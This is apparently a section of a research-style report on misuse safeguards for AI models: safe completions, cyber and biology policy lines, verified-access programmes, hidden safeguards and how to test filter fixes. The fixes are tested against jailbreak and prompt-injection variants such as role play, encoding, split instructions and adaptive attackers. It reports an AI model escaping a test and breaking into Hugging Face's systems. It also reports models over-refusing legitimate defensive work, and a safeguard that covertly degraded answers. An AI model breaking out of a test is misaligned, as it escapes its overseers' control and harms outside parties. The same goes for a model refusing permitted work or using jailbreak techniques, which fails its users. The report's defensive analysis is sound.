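### Whether partial answers help attackers

The main objection to safe completions is that a partial answer can still help an attacker. Unlike a refusal, an overview may tell a novice which methods exist and what to ask next. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models often responded to dual-use biology prompts with warnings and omissions but still helped with the task. A test that only counts refusals would record these responses as ordinary help and would not distinguish a careful overview from a nearly complete protocol. The researchers did not measure whether the responses would have helped anyone cause harm.

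OpenAI's own results partly support the objection. In the controlled experiment, the new model gave unsafe responses to malicious prompts about illegal activity slightly more often than the model trained to refuse. OpenAI says these extra failures were probably less severe, and its grading of unsafe responses does show a shift towards milder harm.

The tests also scored each response separately. An attacker could ask for ten overviews, each within the rules, and combine them, much as Trajectory Labs' testers combined requests to Fable 5.1 that were each defensive on their own. The published figures don't show how much an attacker could collect this way.

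However, comparing partial answers with outright refusals can make the partial answers look worse than they are, because o3 could fully answer a dangerous question that sounded innocent. When asked the same question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge, GPT-5 withheld the figures and offered general safety advice. Safe completions do give more information to attackers who ask openly, since the older models would have refused them.

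A developer can limit what those attackers gain by keeping outright refusals for the most dangerous subjects, where even an overview might save an attacker time. *ALTSTEER* (2026) goes further by having the model refuse the same requests as before but add explanations and safe alternatives to its refusals. That avoids giving attackers partial answers, but a professional whom the model wrongly refuses still doesn't get the help they asked for.

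## Changing the policy and the terms of access

Retraining makes a filter or a model follow the developer's rules more reliably, but some attacks succeed because the rules don't settle whether a request is allowed. For example, a policy might permit repairing software flaws but forbid writing exploits. A request for a test that proves a repair works could fall under either rule, since the test may have to trigger the flaw. In other cases, the answer depends on facts outside the conversation. A penetration tester, hired by a company to break into its systems, sends much the same requests as a criminal.

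A developer can redraw what the model may do, change who may ask for it, or change what happens after a block.

### Where the lines run for cybersecurity

Anthropic's four classes of cyber use for Fable 5 are an attempt to draw these lines in advance. Anthropic gives a reason for each:

- Prohibited uses, such as phishing messages that deliver malware, offer attackers far more than they offer defenders.
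- High-risk dual use covers work that professionals do every day but that imitates an attack, such as privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a system than an account should have). It is legitimate if the right person does it with permission.
- Low-risk dual use, such as testing the protocols that encrypt web traffic, helps defence more often than attack.
- Benign uses, such as taking malware apart to see how it works, carry little or no chance of abuse.

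Permitted and prohibited requests can be very similar. Anthropic treats analysing malware as benign but prohibits debugging it, and both requests might begin with the same pasted file. It also prohibits methods of evading antivirus software because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks, although it acknowledges that defenders use them regularly.

Under one earlier rule, finding a flaw counted as low-risk if other widely available models could find it too, and as high-risk if they could not. A filter could not determine this from the conversation, and the classification could change whenever a rival released a better model. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic adopted a rule that is easier to apply, allowing searches for flaws in source code but not in compiled binaries. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 60% drop in cyber interventions as a drop in false positives, although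 some of the blocks that disappeared had been correct under the old rule.

Developers can also use a written policy to decide which reports to close. Anthropic doesn't treat getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) as a cyber jailbreak, and it publishes those prompts. It also leaves fraud, cheating in games and solving captchas outside the cyber filter. Other filters cover some of these, and the company considers the rest harmless.

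### The August biology update

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, then narrowed the restriction later. It started with a broad filter because its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some harmless sessions stopped in the middle of a task and that the blocking became a running joke.

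In August 2026, after several weeks of work, Anthropic replaced the filter. It rewrote the constitution to add detailed exemptions for benign uses and asked internal and external experts to comment. It generated new training data from the revised text, retrained the filter and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use content. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85% across its products.

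Fable 5 can now explain lab results and symptoms, help students with biology and give clinicians more support. It still passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic says it isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In these subjects, harmful requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones by content. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

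The 85% figure is therefore of little use to a toxicologist. Anthropic has also described it differently over time, applying it to all biology-related fallbacks in August and to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine in September.

Anthropic did not report how well the new filter resists jailbreaks. The company says it requires its filters to be robust, but its statement that this one still "generally" triggers on harmful content is much less informative than an attack success rate. The update also shrank the safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary is now closer to dual-use work. Anthropic says the filter has become better at distinguishing benign from dual-use requests, which would help offset this. Outsiders would need to know the share of attacks caught before and after the update to judge by how much.

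### Filters that read the policy at run time

A filter trained from a constitution has to be retrained on new data whenever the rules change. A filter that reads the written policy along with each piece of content can apply a new rule as soon as someone writes it.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight filters with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. According to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*, each filter takes a policy and the content to check, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Deliberative alignment instead trains the model to recall the rules without having them in the prompt.

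OpenAI uses a similar internal filter, Safety Reasoner. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns how people use it. Anthropic did much the same with Fable 5's biology filter, but had to retrain the filter to adjust it.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these filters with general-purpose models that received the same policies. The last two columns give F1 scores:

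| Model | Correct on every policy at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation test | ToxicChat (chatbot queries) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before filter training | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

The first column understates how well the models judge individual policies. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. With a hypothetical set of five policies, a filter that judged each one correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. Training the 120b model to apply policies clearly helped, and the trained model slightly outscored GPT-5 despite being small.

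OpenAI found that filters trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than filters that read a written policy, and it recommends considering a trained filter for complex risks. Policy-reading filters suit new or changing harms and cases where the developer has too few training examples. Both conditions hold just after someone reports a new jailbreak, so a developer could use a written rule while collecting data for a trained filter.

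Accuracy on ordinary content doesn't show how such a filter would handle a prompt in which an attacker has written instructions to the filter. OpenAI ran a related test in a chat setting, where user messages tried to make the model break a system instruction. The 120b filter resisted 72.8% of the time and the 20b filter 51.2%, compared with 78.0% and 63.9% for the models they were built from. This evidence is only indirect, because OpenAI advises against using these filters for chat, but it is a reason to test the filter itself against jailbreaks before relying on it.

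Reasoning about a policy also takes time and computation. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of total compute to safety reasoning in some launches. Anthropic estimates that its probe and text filter add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, though the two companies may measure this differently. To save computation, OpenAI uses smaller filters to select which content Safety Reasoner should check. OpenAI sometimes runs the check alongside the conversation so the user doesn't have to wait, and intervenes if the check finds a problem.

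### Verified access for security work

No policy wording can separate a penetration tester from a criminal if both send the same prompt. Asking users to explain themselves doesn't help much, because anyone can type a false explanation. In Campbell and colleagues' study, student defenders also got more refusals when they said they had authorisation. With verified access, the developer checks who users are beforehand instead of relying on what they say in the prompt.

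This changes the balance between missed attacks and wrong blocks. Suppose again that a missed attack does 1,000 times as much damage as a wrong block, so the developer should block requests with more than about a 0.1% chance of harm. If 1 in 100 requests for exploit code from the general public is malicious, but only 1 in 10,000 from vetted security firms, the developer should block the public's requests and allow the firms', even if the wording is identical.

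Anthropic was already doing this by May 2025, when it exempted some users from its filters for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It vetted them by hand, checking whether each organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. By April 2026 the two companies had taken different approaches in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that Anthropic was limiting Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, while OpenAI was adding tiers that unlocked more capabilities as users passed stricter checks.

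Anthropic now has tiers too. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers three, which cover its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

| Tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit writing | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
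| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Some activities are off limits in every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Applicants for the higher tiers must provide more evidence. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates and a recent example of client work.

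A criminal who takes over a verified account gets everything the account unlocks, so the programme also sets security rules. Organisations with Red Team Access must use phishing-resistant logins, carry out background checks and work on devices they control. By default, they can use the access only on their own systems. A firm that wants to use Claude on its clients' systems has to apply again.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue turns off the filters that screen cyber requests to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how often each arrangement completes advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login:

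| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Turning off the filters made almost no difference on this test, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself refused. A developer who wants to help professionals with such work has to provide a differently trained model as well as an exemption from the filter. The test contains only the kinds of request that OpenAI reserves for Red, so Blue may still be useful for other requests. It also measures only whether the model responds, not how well the vetting keeps criminals out.

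OpenAI has since limited reduced safeguards on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, to users in the stricter tier, Red. Only organisations can apply for Red. Users with Daybreak Blue get the standard safeguards on both models, so an independent researcher can pass the identity check and still get the same refusals as the public.

### Verified access for life scientists

Verification for cybersecurity doesn't give users access to biology capabilities. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, which gives professionals the research and development help that Fable 5 still withholds. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by September 2026. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic now invites researchers to apply through the same programme for that newer model's advanced capabilities.

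In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. The program is open to selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks help with weaponization.

OpenAI goes further with a specialised version of GPT-5.5. *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* explains that the company trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies on trusted access as the main safeguard. This removes much of the over-refusal that scientists meet with other models, but it leaves less protection if the vetting fails. A malicious employee or someone using a stolen account would not need a jailbreak for questions the model no longer refuses. In September 2026 OpenAI made its Rosalind models available to eligible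 organisations worldwide, so the vetting now has to work across many countries.

### Complaints about verification

Verification takes time and requires users to hand over information. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude to look for easy security improvements in his own product. Claude found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He objected to waiting several business days, sending a passport or identity card, and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. He used an open-weight model instead, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair.

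Anthropic has addressed some of this by setting a two-day target for Defense Access and saying that everyday work, such as reviewing code and patching known flaws, shouldn't need approval. The engineer's task sounds like everyday work, so the filter may have blocked it by mistake, which would be a fault in the filter more than in the verification programme. But a user who is blocked by mistake still has to either apply or go elsewhere.

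Individuals have to show a government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that when Anthropic introduced identity checks, some users worried that this data would be used for other purposes. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a contractor, Persona, holds the images and may use them only to verify identity and prevent fraud. Anthropic can view the records when needed, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them. These limits address concerns about misuse better than concerns about a leak, since Persona still stores the documents for a time.

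Anthropic requires data retention so that it can monitor for misuse by users who have fewer restrictions. *Cyber Use Case*, Anthropic's application form for the programme, excluded organisations whose contracts prevented the company from keeping their data. Anthropic now lets organisations that have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models keep that exemption for internal work, and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will let eligible customers store the data themselves. Individuals without such a contract have to accept retention. Approval for OpenAI's Daybreak doesn't include an exemption from retention either.

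A broader objection, which Moussouris also raised about Fable 5's new cyber filter, is that criminals avoid all these controls. In *The safety penalty*, David Bianco (2026) of the security group Cisco Talos argues that defenders face a "safety penalty" each time a model refuses legitimate work, while attackers can choose open-weight models with few restrictions. He gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so the company switched to an open-weight model, and the switch delayed its response.

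This is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders at a critical moment. It also shows that a two-day review for verified access is too slow for a company already under attack. Hugging Face could switch models quickly because hosting them is its business, but Bianco doubts that most organisations could do the same. They can apply for access in advance, but Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that approved users may still have some requests blocked.

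Like Moussouris's argument, Bianco's is strongest for tasks that many models can do. He writes that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. But OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's core that could give an attacker extra privileges. If open-weight models can't match that, keeping such a model from criminals still denies them something valuable.

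Both developers reply that their best models should go to defenders first. OpenAI argues that defenders have less and less time to prepare before attackers use AI at scale, and that broad access for trusted users is worth the added risk. One of its early testers, the security company SpecterOps, reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber finished in under a day work that earlier models had not managed after weeks of intermittent effort. This is a customer's account on OpenAI's own website, but a benefit of that kind would justify the trouble of applying. Defenders benefit only if they get access, however, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models that August.

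### Fallback and account action

The developer can make blocks less disruptive for users without special access. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an Opus model. This makes sense when the danger comes from abilities the weaker model lacks. An attacker can't use those abilities, and a student whose question the filter blocked by mistake still gets an answer. The blogger thezvi found that Fable 5 would not discuss its own safety report, but that Opus 4.8 handled the questions well.

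A better fallback model makes false positives less disruptive for users without any change to the filter. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 scored 52.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, so a user whose harmless task moves to Opus 5 may lose very little. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, however, only biology tasks went to Opus 5, while cyber tasks went to the older Opus 4.8.

Falling back to a weaker model protects less well when that model's help would also be dangerous. Opus can write malware too, so its own training and filters have to stop such requests. ./techtipsy complains that the older model also tried to prevent him from securing his product, so a legitimate user can face two sets of safeguards in a row. Attackers can also combine models. Trajectory Labs' testers used a weaker one to finish exploits that Fable 5.1 would not write.

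The developer can also act against the account. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw verified access at any time if it sees policy violations. Using that access to serve customers without approval is grounds for removal. Since most blocks may be mistakes, a developer needs to see a pattern of misuse before suspending anyone, such as the repeated high-priority flags that Anthropic's self-assessment system collects.

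A ban does little if the banned user can easily open another account. Anthropic says that people who copy its models' abilities on an industrial scale often use thousands of fake accounts. Identity checks make this harder, which is an argument for using them even though users dislike them. But banned users can still switch to models on their own machines, as Bianco reports state-sponsored attackers did after the leading developers banned them.

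### Visible and hidden safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic tried hiding a safeguard from users. Fable 5 launched with restrictions on its use for building advanced language models, including designing the systems that train them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description of these restrictions in its safety report. Fable 5 would still answer flagged requests instead of falling back to another model, but the system would make the answers less useful, for example by altering the prompt, without telling the user.

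Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that enforcing the ban through safeguards would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that developers use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

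By June 10, a day after the launch, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Users would see when a flagged request fell back to Opus 4.8, though the rule itself would stay in place. The developer and blogger Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction entirely.

Hiding a safeguard does help against adaptive attackers, because they can learn from a visible block which wording failed. This was a weakness of Claude's self-assessment when Anthropic tested it as a live block. A developer who makes a safeguard visible may therefore need a wider safety margin for the same protection, which would block more harmless requests. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as the company refined its filters "to respond to new threats".

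But hidden safeguards make each false positive more harmful. A user who sees a block can rephrase the question, use another model or complain, while one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build on it, and the developer never hears about the mistake. Even at a rate of 0.03%, every researcher in the field has reason to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate. Silent monitoring, such as self-assessment, reveals just as little to attackers and leaves honest users' answers unchanged.

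## Testing a fix against new variants

When a developer changes a filter, a model or a policy in response to an attack, that attack usually stops working. That alone doesn't show that the change blocks other attacks in the same category. A filter may have learned only the wording of the reported attacks, and the next attacker will use different wording.

To find out, the developer can test the fix on attacks that differ more and more from the examples behind it, then check older attacks and let people try to break it. For a fix aimed at role play, the tests might look like this:

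| Test | Example | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Seen form | The same story frame with new harmful requests | Whether the fix depends on that frame |
| Held-out variants | Other frames, such as a game or an interview | Whether it stops variants the developer didn't think of |
| Left-out category | Ciphers, if the training data contained none | Whether other unfamiliar techniques get through |
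| Older categories | Attacks that earlier updates stopped | Whether new attacks get through |
| Adaptive attackers | People or programs that revise the attack after each failure | Whether someone with more time, skill or information would succeed |

Every test also needs harmless prompts in the same form, because a filter that blocked everything would pass all five.

### Seen forms and held-out variants

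A perfect score on a familiar form of attack can mean very little. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained a small filter to detect prompt injection, text that tries to override an application's instructions to a model, such as a command hidden in an email the model is summarising. Injections and jailbreaks have different aims, but attackers disguise them in many of the same ways, and developers screen for both with similar filters.

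Akhi set aside a random tenth of the training prompts for testing, and the filter classified all of them correctly. But 70% of these test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a prompt left in the training data, so the filter could have scored well by recognizing templates. A failure would have been more informative, since it would have pointed to a fault in the training or the labels.

Held-out variants are harder for a filter to stop than the forms it was trained on. The filter that Peng and colleagues retrained did slightly worse on them, though it still stopped most of the attacks. Passing this test is stronger evidence when the variants differ more from the training examples, and the developer chooses the variants.

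Akhi's next experiment shows how a fix can pass this test and still be a poor fix. The original filter had trained on no encoded attacks and none that split an instruction into pieces. Akhi added 24 examples, 15 encoded and 9 split. The retrained filter then caught every attack in a test with different codes, opening phrases and ways of splitting the text. Akhi also wrote 200 prompts in formats that appeared nowhere in the original data, half of them harmless:

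| Prompts in new formats | Before the 24 examples | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Encoded attacks caught | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Harmless encoded prompts allowed | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Split attacks caught | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Harmless split prompts allowed | 76.7% | 35.3% |

All 24 examples were attacks, and the training data contained no harmless prompts in these forms, so the filter learned to treat the form as a sign of an attack. A developer who tested only attacks would have reported that the fix worked on new variants, but the filter would have blocked nine out of ten programmers who pasted in encoded data.

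### Categories and datasets left out of training

Leaving a whole category of attack out of training shows how a filter might handle a technique that nobody has reported yet. Akhi tested the original filter on a set that included encoded, split and foreign-language attacks, none of which it had been trained on, and its accuracy was 75.5%. Labelling every prompt in the set an attack would have been 66.0% accurate. The filter caught 88.1% of the split attacks but only 18.2% of the encoded ones, probably because splitting leaves the words readable and encoding hides them.

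More training data of the same kinds didn't improve accuracy, which was 76.2% with a quarter of the data and about the same with all of it. Larger versions of the filter did no better than smaller ones.

Commercial-scale filters have the same weakness. Yang and colleagues gave Llama Guard 100 plainly harmful prompts, and it caught 72. When they disguised the same prompts with three techniques they considered absent from its training, it caught 50, 20 and 12, and the lowest figure was again for encoded text.

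Sangfor's updates provide a similar test on a filter in service, because Ming and colleagues scored each version on threats that it had not yet trained on. These are the F1 scores for two jailbreak techniques:

| Technique | Original filter | After updates for other threats | After its own update |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

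Four updates for other threats came before the role-play update, and five came before the one for mathematical notation. These earlier updates helped a little, but most of the improvement against each technique came from examples of that technique. A low score on a left-out category means that the developer will depend on noticing the next technique quickly. The last fix may still have worked, since a repair for role play need not stop ciphers.

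The test works only if the developer knows what data the filter was trained on. ProtectAI v2, a public injection filter, caught every encoded attack in Akhi's main test without being trained on Akhi's data. Akhi suggests that ProtectAI v2's own training covered more types of attack. But the filter also allowed only 12% of the harmless encoded prompts in new formats, so it may block encoded text whether or not it is harmful.

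Developers can also leave a whole dataset out of training and test the filter on it. Prompts collected by one team tend to share a style, which a filter can learn to recognize instead of the attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured this effect using linear probes trained on 18 public datasets, with about 105,000 prompts covering jailbreaks, injections, plain harmful requests and harmless text. In the usual test, which mixes all the datasets before setting some prompts aside, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmless prompt a higher risk score than an attack 0.4% of the time. When Fomin left out each dataset in turn and tested the probe on it, this error rate rose to 8.8%. Across four models, the increase ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

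Several of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognizing which dataset a prompt came from can reveal whether it is an attack. A simple classifier could identify the source 89% of the time from the same activations that the probe used. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as removing the signals that best identify each dataset, and none closed the gap. Removing those signals made the probe slightly worse, apparently because they overlap with the signals that distinguish attacks from harmless prompts.

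The results behind the average also vary widely. Accuracy on one dataset fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the probe was trained without it, while accuracy on another fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of one set of injections, and a probe on a small Qwen model caught none of them. A developer therefore can't assume that a different filter will show the average drop from a published test.

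Fomin also left whole categories out of the training data. For plain harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with the entire category left out. For jailbreaks, it fell only from 70.8% to 69.8%. This small drop may not mean that the probe handles new kinds of jailbreak well. The two datasets in the jailbreak category were very different, one mostly role play and the other multilingual, so training on one may have helped the probe little with the other. Some of the mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks and may have stayed in the training data.

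On unfamiliar data, a filter can flag more harmless prompts as well as miss attacks. An injection filter from the company deepset caught 98.3% of the attacks in deepset's own test data and flagged none of the harmless prompts. On Akhi's data, it caught every attack but flagged 332 of 418 harmless prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses two outside test sets, only one of which includes harmless prompts that resemble injections. Comparing results on the two helps show where a filter's false positives come from.

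### Protection lost through updates

Training on a new attack can make a filter or model worse at things it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. So the developer has to keep the old tests and run them after every update.

Yang and colleagues compared two ways of updating the AdaptiveGuard filter to recognize new attacks. Adjusting all its weights lowered its F1 score on ordinary prompts to 80, while training only a small set of added weights kept it at about 85. The filter usually learned the new attacks completely with either method, so testing it only on those attacks would not have revealed the difference.

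In another experiment, Yang and colleagues updated a single filter for ten attacks in a row. They tested it on each attack only right after the update for that attack, and it caught all the test prompts. They conclude that the filter remembered the earlier attacks, but the experiment doesn't show whether it could still catch the first attack after learning the tenth.

Sangfor does run that test. The first update to its filter was for jailbreaks written in classical Chinese, and the filter scored 96.7 on them. Five updates later it scored 96.2, and it never fell below 95.2 in between. Ming and colleagues attribute this to training each version from the same starting model on all the examples kept so far, instead of continuing from the latest filter. This method also lets a developer discard a bad update without carrying its effects into the next version.

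Retesting still found some losses. In the fifth update, the first stage of training lowered scores on four earlier threats by 1.5 to 2.0 points. A second stage, which trains on old and new threats together, raised all four to no more than half a point below their previous scores. The score on one general moderation test fell by 4.0 points in the fourth update and later recovered most of the loss.

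Sangfor applies its five-point limit on losses for earlier threats by comparing each new version only with the one in service. A filter could therefore lose four points in each of five updates, 20 in total, and still pass every time. This didn't happen at Sangfor, but a developer could guard against it by also comparing each new version's score with the best so far.

Keeping every old example in the training data takes more and more compute as a large model goes through many rounds of training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies replay, a method that needs less compute because it mixes only 500 stored examples, 350 harmful prompts and 150 harmless ones, into every 5,000 new ones. The study compares training on stored answers, training the model to match its original word probabilities, and doing both.

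A model can lose much of its protection against jailbreaks during further training if nothing preserves it. In *MetaDefense* (2025), an attacker fine-tunes a small Qwen model, then tries to jailbreak it. With ordinary fine-tuning, attack success rose from 41.4% after 20 passes through the data to 74.3% after 100. Five published defences did little better, ending between 69.2% and 75.3%, while the paper's own method held the rate to 2.4%. This is a worst case, because a developer's own updates are not meant to weaken the model.

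### Attackers who are free to adapt

The tests so far use attacks prepared in advance. Fomin notes that adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences that did well on fixed tests, including twelve that Nasr and colleagues bypassed in 2025.

The result of a test depends on what the attacker knows. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave an automated attacker full access to a model and to the detector guarding it. One earlier detector caught almost no attacks, while the researchers' own detector still caught 85% on one model. They designed the attack on their own detector themselves, so someone else might find a stronger one. Customers of a commercial service can't see the model's weights or the filter's scores. Passing a test with full access is therefore strong evidence for a defence, but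 a defence that fails may still stop attackers who see only the replies.

They also combine the model's resistance with the detector's in one measure:

e = a × (1 − d)

Here a is the share of attacks that jailbreak the model, d is the share the detector catches, and e is the share that succeed undetected. If 80% of attacks jailbreak the model and the detector catches 90%, then 8% succeed undetected. The developer has to measure a and d on the same adaptive attacks, because an attacker may have to weaken the jailbreak to get it past the detector.

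A developer can run automated attackers after every update, whereas testing each one with people would be too slow and expensive. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which one model looks for jailbreaks and learns from its failed attempts, while a second model trains to resist the jailbreaks. The attacking model starts with strategies from published papers, so human testers may still find techniques that it would not try.

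### Repeated attack and defence in a game

Researchers rarely get to follow many people as they attack, repair and attack again. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) does this using 563,349 attack records from Tensor Trust, an online game played between June 2023 and February 2024.

Each player guards a virtual bank account by writing instructions for a language model. The model should reply "access granted" only to someone who enters the player's secret code. Other players submit text to make it grant access anyway or reveal the code, and they take part of the balance if they get in. The account's owner can read every attack in full and rewrite the instructions in response.

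Chen and colleagues grouped attacks into families according to how much text they shared. They looked for breaches after which the owner changed the defence, then compared how often the same family succeeded before and after the change. In 218 cases, the family attacked the account in both periods:

| Target of the attacks | Success before the change | Success after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Players who changed their defence | 54% | 24% |
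| Other players, over the same periods | 30% | 28% |

The changed defences probably account for most of the drop. If the models had improved or the attackers had become less skilled, success against other players should have fallen too, but it hardly did. When owners left a defence unchanged after a breach, later attacks from the same family succeeded 55% of the time, about as often as they had against the changed defences before their repair. This comparison is weaker because owners returned within a week after only 27% of all breaches, so many of the unchanged accounts had probably been abandoned and may have had poor defences to begin with.

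Players also chose when to change a defence, and attackers chose whether to return. In a stricter analysis of 203 breaches, the attack success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against repaired accounts than against other players (95% interval 13.3 to 36.2 points).

A family in this study is much narrower than an attack category. A research assistant who checked pairs of attacks from the same families judged all of them to be edited copies. Chen and colleagues also repeated the analysis with stricter and looser definitions of a family, which shows how far the repairs carried over:

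| Later attacks that count as the same | Extra fall in success against repaired accounts | Breaches compared |
|---|---:|---:|
| The same text | 47.4 points | 126 |
| Very similar text | 37.8 points | 169 |
| Similar text (main analysis) | 24.5 points | 203 |
| Loosely similar text | 16.5 points | 193 |

The fixes helped most against the exact text used in the original breach, and less as the wording changed. The four rows use different sets of breaches, but the 95% intervals for the first and last do not overlap. This is the pattern to expect when people fix the specific example but only part of the technique behind it.

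The game resembles the jailbreak problem in that real people choose the attacks and can change them after a failure, and the defender often works from a single example. However, the defences are short instructions that players wrote for 2023 models, with no separate filter or retraining. An attacker in the game can also win by getting the model to output one fixed phrase, while someone using a jailbreak usually needs a detailed and correct answer.

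The game also barely penalizes players for false positives. It checks only that the model still accepts the access code, so a player can tell the model to reject everything else. A developer with millions of legitimate users can't do that. The study is therefore good evidence that a repair can help against close copies of a real attack, but developers can't use its figures to predict how much a filter update would reduce jailbreaks.

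### Whether raising the cost is enough

A defence that adaptive attackers can defeat may still be worth having if defeating it takes more time, skill or money. A bored teenager may give up after an hour, and a scammer may find it cheaper to use another model. An attacker who needs help with every step of a long project has to get past the defence many times.

The opposing argument is that only the first attacker has to do the full work, because others can copy a working prompt. Tensor Trust gives some support to this. Attacks with text that a player had first received from someone else succeeded 16.4% of the time (about 6 attempts per success), compared with 4.1% (about 24 attempts) for text that nobody had used before. Part of the gap arises because players tended to copy attacks that had already worked, but a real attacker can do the same. Within a week, players also reused 10.0% of the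 attacks that had broken their own defences, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that they had never received.

An attack success rate per attempt doesn't settle the dispute, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success per attempt | Chance of success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
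|---|---:|---:|
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

A fix that cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 20% to 2% per attempt greatly reduces the risk from someone who tries ten times, but does little against someone who tries a hundred. Adaptive attackers will usually succeed more often than they would with independent attempts, because they learn from each failure. Developers should report how the chance of success grows with the number of attempts.

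Developers should also report how long it took testers of known skill to find a working attack. Anthropic did something close to this when it recorded how many hours red-teamers needed to find universal jailbreaks. The results should include testers who gave up, since leaving them out makes the defence look easier to break than it was. Hours alone can mislead if a program searches for the attack, so developers should count queries and money spent as well.

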